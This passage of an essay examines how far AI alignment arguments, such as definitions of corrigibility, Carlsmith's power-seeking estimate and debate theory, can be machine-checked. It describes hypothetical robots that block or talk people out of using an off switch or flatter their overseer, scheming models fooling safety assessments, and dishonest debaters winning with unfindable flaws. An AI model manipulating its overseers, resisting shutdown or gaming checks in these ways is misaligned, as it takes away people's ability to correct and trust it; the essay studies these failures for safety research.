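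Machine checking would reveal no further problems, because the remaining ones lie outside the model. Suppose Alice sees smoke and reaches for the button, thinking that the robot has started a fire. The robot truthfully tells her that the smoke is coming from the toaster, so she deals with the toaster instead. The repaired definition classifies this robot as incorrigible, because Alice wanted it to stop and it didn't. Now suppose another robot flatters Alice for weeks so that she never wants to stop it. The definition classifies this robot as corrigible.

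| Robot | Should it count as corrigible? | Never blocks the button | Repaired definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and stops when Alice presses | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Blocks the button | No | Fails | Fails |
| Does nothing | Arguably not | Passes | Fails |
| Talks Alice out of pressing | No | Passes | Fails |
| Carries on after she presses | No | Passes | Fails |
| Tells her about the toaster | Yes | Passes | Fails |
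| Flatters her for weeks beforehand | No | Passes | Passes |

The repaired definition is now too narrow in one place and still too broad in another. Fixing both would require a distinction between informing Alice and manipulating her, which is another vague concept that needs explication. Harms's formula was also meant to discourage manipulation, but it rewarded an AI system for serving garbage.

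We can learn more about the repaired definition by dropping assumptions. The claim that the robot ends up off when Alice wants it to stop still holds if we drop the requirement that it otherwise works. That leaves 8 robots, 2 of which block the button when Alice doesn't want to press it. This does no harm in a single round, but if Alice changed her mind later, the button would be blocked. The test has exposed the model's assumption that there is only one round.

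If a theorem still holds without one of its assumptions, it may simply be stronger than its author thought. In *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer*, Benzmüller (2020) dropped some of Gödel's premises and modified others, and the argument became valid in weaker logics without modal collapse. But the formal translation may instead have supplied the content of the missing premises, as it did in Oppenheimer and Zalta's first one-premise proof.

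We can also compare the original definition with a rival under which a robot is corrigible if it ends up off whenever Alice wants it to stop. Eighteen robots satisfy the original, eight satisfy the rival, and six satisfy both. Neither definition implies the other, because the persuader satisfies only the original and a robot that blocks the button before Alice wants to press it satisfies only the rival. People who disagree about the definitions could discuss those two robots instead of arguing about the word "corrigible".

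Comparing rival definitions can also show that they are more alike than they seem. Kirchner and colleagues describe how researchers compared the repairs to Gödel's argument by testing mathematically whether the positive properties form an *ultrafilter*, a kind of collection that, for each property, contains either it or its opposite but not both. The positive properties form one in Scott's version, which suffers from modal collapse. In both Anderson's and Fitting's repairs, which had seemed quite different, the result holds only for a restricted notion of positive property. When definitions do differ, both may be worth keeping. Brun (2026) analyses how a single task of explication can have several solutions.

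### Writing out the bridging premise

For the repaired definition, the bridging premise would be roughly that *in every situation this robot meets in Alice's kitchen, if she wants it to stop, she presses the button and it stops, and otherwise it works.* Together with the definition, this implies that the robot ends up off whenever Alice wants it to stop.

Written out like this, the premise contains the conclusion, so anyone who could establish the premise would not need the theorem. A theorem helps when its assumptions are easier to check than its conclusion, as in the proof that the kettle can't overflow. In many alignment theorems, the assumptions are harder to check. The off-switch theorem derives a robot's behaviour from its beliefs and goals, but people can observe a trained system's behaviour much more easily than its beliefs or goals. Such a theorem may still help explain the behaviour,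 or help designers anticipate problems in robots that nobody has built yet, but it isn't a practical way to certify a particular robot.

It also helps to split the premise into claims that different people can check. The first claim is that the model includes every way the robot can influence Alice. The flattering robot is a counterexample. The second is that "Alice wants it to stop" has a definite meaning even when she is undecided or misinformed, as she was about the smoke. The third is that training has produced a robot that behaves as required even in situations nobody has tested.

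Engineers can collect evidence for the claim about training by running trials, though rare failures are easy to miss. If a robot ignores the button once in 1,000 times, there is about a 74% chance that 300 independent trials will show no failures. More trials would make such failures easier to catch, but they would not show whether Alice wanted the robot to stop when she mistook the toaster for a fire.

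## How much conceptual alignment work could be checked

An argument about AI usually has several steps, and different kinds of evidence could settle them. Suppose someone argues that the kitchen robot is too dangerous to sell because it will probably avoid its off switch. They reason that most rankings of its end states put some job above Off, so a robot with a random ranking would usually avoid the switch, and that training has left this robot with a ranking close to random. Lean could check the count of rankings and the inference that a robot with a near-random ranking will probably avoid the switch. Only experiments could show what training did to the robot. People would have to judge whether avoiding the switch makes it too dangerous to sell, and they might judge a robot that makes tea differently from one that runs a power station.

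| Kind of step | Question it raises | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | A kernel, once someone has stated both exactly |
| Mathematical claim | Is this premise a theorem? | A kernel, once someone has a proof |
| Empirical premise | Is this true of real AI systems or people? | Observation and experiment |
| Judgement of relevance | Does this bear on what we care about, and how much? | People, by thinking |

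Whether a step is a mathematical claim or an empirical premise can depend on how its terms are defined. "Capable agents avoid shutdown" is a mathematical claim if "capable" means optimal for a randomly drawn reward function, but an empirical premise if it refers to the models that AI companies will release next year. An author who proves the mathematical version and then relies on the empirical one has left out a bridging premise. Lean can't detect the omission, because the meaning of "capable" changes in the prose around the theorem.

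### Six premises and one multiplication

Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is convenient to sort because he divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what having power would let them do.

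| Premise | Estimate | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Watching AI progress |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Evidence about companies and governments |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Experiments on training, perhaps with help from theorems |
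| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage, say over \$1 trillion | 65% | Deploying them and finding out |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | No safe experiment |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Moral judgement |

The inference from the six estimates to the total is the chain rule of probability, and it is the part a machine can check:

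```lean
example : (0.65 * 0.80 * 0.40 * 0.65 * 0.40 * 0.95 : ℚ)
    = 0.051376 := by norm_num
```

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%, though nobody disputed the arithmetic. Someone who gives every premise 90% gets 53%. The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, but Lean treats 0.40 as just a number and can't check whether Carlsmith estimated it that way.

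The multiplication also limits how much a theorem could change the total. Proving the third premise would raise the total from 5% to about 13%, while proving the last would add a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the theorems about power-seeking bear on the third premise, but none comes close to proving it, because "much harder" compares two engineering projects. The information bound by Marklund and colleagues comes closest, but its size depends on quantities nobody has measured.

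Another judgement, about relevance, has no row of its own. The product is the probability that all six premises hold, so it leaves out any catastrophe that happens by another route. A reader has to decide whether those routes matter before taking 5% as an estimate of the danger from AI.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues for much greater danger without listing probabilities. It claims that AI progress won't stop at human level, that superintelligent AI is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way, that it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, that building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. If "very likely" means at least 90%, it follows mathematically that the claims about goal-oriented behaviour and wrong goals are both true with probability at least 80%,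 whether or not they are independent. But the support for "very likely" comes from how AI systems are trained and from analogies with earlier systems. The paper's evidence that progress won't stop at human level isn't something anyone would try to prove in Lean. That evidence includes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and soon far surpassed human professionals.

### An argument that mathematics decides

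Whether two FairBots cooperate, by contrast, is a conceptual question about agents that a proof can settle. Once someone defines "prove" exactly, Löb's theorem shows that they do cooperate. Without that definition, a sensible person could argue that they never do, since each is waiting for a proof about the other, and people could have kept debating the question by intuition.

The FairBot theorem needs no empirical premise, because it is about the programs themselves. Someone who had been 70% sure that two FairBots would defect against each other should be almost certain after seeing the proof that they cooperate. No proof could justify such a large change in confidence in Carlsmith's conclusion. A bridging premise is needed only if someone uses the theorem to predict how trained neural networks will treat each other.

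How much of a conceptual argument could be checked seems to depend on what it is about. A large part of the argument can be mathematics when people write the rules themselves, as they do for a debate protocol, a gatekeeper or a game between programs. Arguments about what training will produce usually have only a small mathematical part, which doesn't include the premises people dispute. Most of the well-known arguments for worrying about AI are of this second kind. Arguments for particular safety methods are often a mixture of the two.

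### Proofs have become cheap

Until recently, another obstacle was that people had to find the proofs themselves, but that has changed very quickly. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) mentions AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean and performed at silver-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Later that year, an OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof that Bastounis and colleagues examined.

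Alignment theory needs both proofs and counterexamples, so this is good news for anyone with a precise conjecture. But these problems already had exact statements when the AI systems started on them, and few alignment problems do.

Irving, who wrote the Lean version of the debate theorem, expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a proof gives AI systems a fully verifiable reward, and that they are better at tasks with such rewards. They could expand a set of candidate conjectures, prove them or find counterexamples, and run numerical experiments, which would free researchers to "play in definition space".

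Once proofs are easy to produce, most of the effort goes into choosing definitions and deciding which theorems to prove. Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving and colleagues started in 2026, suggests in its founding post that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It adds that current models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove.

### How much reading a checked theorem saves

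The main argument for machine-checking AI-written research is that it saves reading time. Miranda cites a colleague's complaint that language models produce text faster than anyone can read it. People skim it, trust it and end up confident of things they can't explain. Miranda responds that a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very long, but its statement is short. If Lean's kernel checks the proof, a person only has to check that the Lean statement expresses the theorem. He concedes that checking the statement isn't trivial and that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

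The saving depends on how the text divides between what a person must read and what a kernel can check.

| Result | A person reads | The kernel checks | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | One sentence, if they trust Mathlib's definitions | 17 million lines | Nearly all |
| Duclaux and colleagues on FairBot and similar programs | Ten main definitions | Most of 159,000 lines | Nearly all |
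| "More options are never worse" | A three-line statement | A one-line proof | About a quarter |
| Conitzer's argument about shutdown, if someone formalized it | Four assumptions and the terms in them | A one-sentence proof | Almost none |

Lines are a crude measure, because a line of a definition can take much longer to assess than a line of a proof. Let $d$ be the number of lines in the definitions and statement, $p$ the number in the proof, and $w$ the number of proof lines a person could read in the time it takes to assess one line of definition. The share of reading time that the kernel saves is

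$$\frac{p}{p + wd}.$$

Suppose a paper on corrigibility has 200 lines of definitions and 300 lines of proof. If every line takes the same time to check, the kernel saves the reader 60% of the work. If each line of definition takes ten times as long, because the reader has to imagine robots that satisfy the definition but shouldn't, the saving falls to 13%. For a 17-million-line proof with a one-sentence statement, even a $w$ of 1,000 would not noticeably reduce the saving.

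Sharing definitions greatly reduces how much a reader has to assess. Suppose 50 papers each have a five-line statement, 200 lines of their own definitions, and a 300-line proof that the machine checks. A careful reader then has 10,250 lines to assess. If all 50 papers use the same 200 lines of definitions, the reader has 450. Mathlib saves mathematicians so much time in this way, and the saving is a better reason to build a common library of alignment definitions than any single theorem would be. The papers don't have to agree on what corrigibility is, because two or three rival definitions would still be far less to read than 50.

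Miranda is more ambitious and thinks most of what we care about, including love, could be expressed mathematically. He may be right in principle, but a definition of love that captured much of what people mean by it would be enormously long, and somebody would have to read it. The argument about reading effort works well for Fermat's Last Theorem because the theorem is simple to state.

### Whether checking works as a filter

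If AI systems wrote thousands of alignment papers a month, reviewers would want a quick test to remove the bad ones. Resolution argues that theory can provide such a test, and mainly wants it as a filter that misses different mistakes from the ones experiments miss. It says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but its argument supports a weaker claim. It expects its own theories and proofs to be toy versions of the real problem, and says that even a formal proof could always gain from an additional experiment.

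For example, suppose that 10% of false results get past an experiment and 10% get past an attempt to prove a version of them in a simplified model. If the two checks' errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If the experiment and the model rest on the same mistaken assumptions about AI systems, as many as 10% could get past both.

The history of debate shows that the two filters can differ. The original mathematical model assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a false argument. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes then exposed this assumption by running debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could locate. The honest debater could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that a real mistake would be easy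 to point out.

Theory can also cover cases that experiments can't. Irving says current AI systems manage only a couple of turns of adversarial back-and-forth before their accuracy decays. Experiments with them therefore can't show how a long debate between much stronger systems would go, but a mathematical model can at least describe one. He thinks AI companies neglect theory because experiments have worked so well for them for so long.

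A negative result in a toy model can be particularly useful. If a safety method fails even in a model with reliable human judges and cooperative training, it will probably fail without them, unless the model also left out something that would have helped. Success in the same model is weaker evidence, because those favorable conditions may not hold in reality. Irving wants Resolution to publish obstacles as prominently as successes, and points out that some of the best-known results in complexity theory are obstacles to proving things.

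*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the best reasons to doubt that such filters will be enough. It considers a programme in which each generation of AI systems helps to study the next. The programme ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next system is to be *scheming*, that is, secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Proving a mathematical result is one of the paper's examples of a "crisp" task, where experts can reliably agree on which answers are correct. But the assessment also requires judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and combining many uncertain results. Human judgement can be systematically wrong on these "fuzzy" tasks, so training AI systems to satisfy human reviewers teaches them to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

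They list five reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to catch than errors in human research, and machine-checking helps with some of them. Reviewers may struggle to spot mistakes that no person would make, but a kernel will reject an invalid step however strange it is. Some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow, but the Riemann proof shows that people can still know the conclusion is true if they understand the statement. Checking solves the problem of research volume only if the definitions are short or shared. It catches invalid proofs that were made plausible to please reviewers, but not unfaithful definitions produced by the same pressure. Checking doesn't help with the last reason, that AI systems with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. A shared library could make this worse, because one bad definition would affect every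 paper that used it.

Keeping only the theorems that an AI system can prove can also favour bad definitions. Suppose an AI system writes 100 formal versions of a claim about corrigible agents, 10 of them faithful. The faithful ones are hard to prove, and it proves 1 of the 10. Many of the unfaithful ones are weak or vacuous, so it proves 30 of the other 90. Only 1 of the 31 proved theorems is faithful, so filtering has reduced the faithful share from 10% to about 3%. A stronger prover would help because it would prove more of the hard versions. Requiring each definition to pass tests on clear cases before anyone uses it in a proof would also help.

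Someone then has to combine the surviving results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system isn't scheming, and that all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the system is scheming, and that each paper would always be reassuring if it weren't scheming and reassuring half the time if it were. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that makes all ten papers reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, more than 90 times as high.

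Lean could verify both calculations, and each of the ten papers could contain a correct, machine-checked theorem. The factor of 90 comes entirely from whether the papers share an assumption that might be wrong, and a reader has to notice that. Irving co-wrote this paper and founded Resolution, whose launch post cites it as a detailed account of how automation might fail. So Resolution and Bowkis and colleagues are not really opposed. The paper describes a part of the problem that a filter for proofs doesn't address, and Resolution is betting that the filter is still worth having.

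### Whether a definition is progress

Vanessa Kosoy's defence of theory doesn't depend on filtering. She wants a theory that starts from general assumptions, such as that people are approximately rational and that the laws of nature are simple, and explains which factors make an AI system safe or unsafe. She doesn't expect to prove theorems about a particular system and its training data. Engineers would instead keep track of how reality differs from the theory, and test what they build. On this view, stating the right theorem is already an achievement, partly because people could then ask an AI system to prove it. This was speculative when she suggested it, but the proof is now the easy part, which strengthens her case.

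Cryptography is the best precedent. RESI, a research institute that the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded with the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, says that people used to build codes, watch others break them and patch them. Progress became much faster once researchers had exact definitions of security. One common definition requires, roughly, that seeing an encrypted message doesn't help an attacker work out anything about its content. Suppose Alice always encrypts "yes" in the same way, using a public key. An attacker can encrypt "yes" themselves and compare the results, so her method fails the definition even if nobody can reverse the encryption. The definition exposed a weakness in a whole class of methods before anyone had to exploit it. RESI hopes to do the same for AI safety, and notes that an impossibility result can show that a problem needs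 restating.

The comparison with cryptography has limits. A cryptographer can usually specify what an attacker sees and how much computing power the attacker has, but the specification may not match reality. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by measuring how long a device took to do its calculations, information that the security proofs had left out. A similar specification for alignment would have to include every way in which an AI system could influence the people who supervise it.

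Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal verification, warns that formal methods don't check the assumptions people give them. Dougherty imagined an alien sending a gigabyte of code in the proof assistant Coq that proves the Riemann hypothesis. The file would be evidence, but people who didn't understand it wouldn't be obliged to believe it. Dougherty estimated that splitting a million lines of the code among 1,000 experts would only double or triple the assurance people get from trusting the computer.

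Alpöge's 17 million lines were much like that file, and Lean's community accepted them within a day. That counts against Dougherty's example as a claim about mathematical truth, but the community already had a vetted statement of the theorem. If the alien sent a gigabyte of code proving that its AI system was corrigible, using the alien's own definition of "corrigible", Dougherty's warning would apply in full. Splitting the definitions among 1,000 readers wouldn't help much, because a flaw may lie in how the parts fit together.

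Other critics accept that people need to be able to state theorems about advanced AI, but think this is far from enough. They doubt that anyone can write down realistic assumptions about biased humans, or that a proof about a simple system will carry over to a large neural network. Kosoy replies that some properties don't depend on the details of a system, and that a theory may not need a detailed model of human bias. Neither side has much evidence yet. Physics gives some reason for hope, since engineers can design steel beams without a theory of the atoms in them (Irving makes a similar comparison), though someone first had to discover which properties of steel mattered.

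### What they disagree about

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is much harder than Irving does. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate between them at a conference in August 2026, in which they raised their hands to show how strongly they disagreed with each other's claims. Yudkowsky said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligent AI. Irving strongly disagreed.

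Irving told 80,000 Hours, though, that the right time to slow down AI development was now or some time ago, and that researchers won't be able to specify a superintelligent system's utility function before it is too late. He expects them to fail if safety requires that much precision. He hopes it doesn't, and that training can correct moderate errors as long as a system starts close enough to good behaviour. He also hopes that the mathematics is shallow. Few people have worked on the problem, so talented newcomers might find good definitions in months, whereas a theory that took decades to build would arrive too late.

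Poor definitions need to be caught sooner in alignment than in mathematics. Mathematicians usually discover that a definition is poor by using it, and then they replace it. Alignment allows fewer retries, which Irving illustrates by supposing that each new generation of AI has a 20% chance of a capability failure and a 20% chance of an alignment failure. After a capability failure, the company has a disappointing product and tries again, but after an alignment failure, the system takes over. At that rate, the chance of getting through three generations without an alignment failure is about 51%.

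None of these people disputes that a kernel can check a proof, or that a person has to judge whether the definitions fit. They disagree about whether a fairly short set of definitions can capture enough of how trained AI systems behave, and whether anyone will find it in time. Those are empirical questions, and Irving has suggested a project that would help answer the first. Researchers have found that training a language model to write insecure code can make it praise dictators. They have also found that a model with a preference for owls can pass that preference to another model through lists of numbers unrelated to owls. Irving would like a simple mathematical model of training that reproduces both effects. If someone built one and it predicted a new effect before anyone had seen it, that would be good evidence that short definitions can capture much of how trained systems behave. If every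 new effect needed another page of assumptions, the critics would have the stronger case, even if Lean accepted all the resulting theorems.
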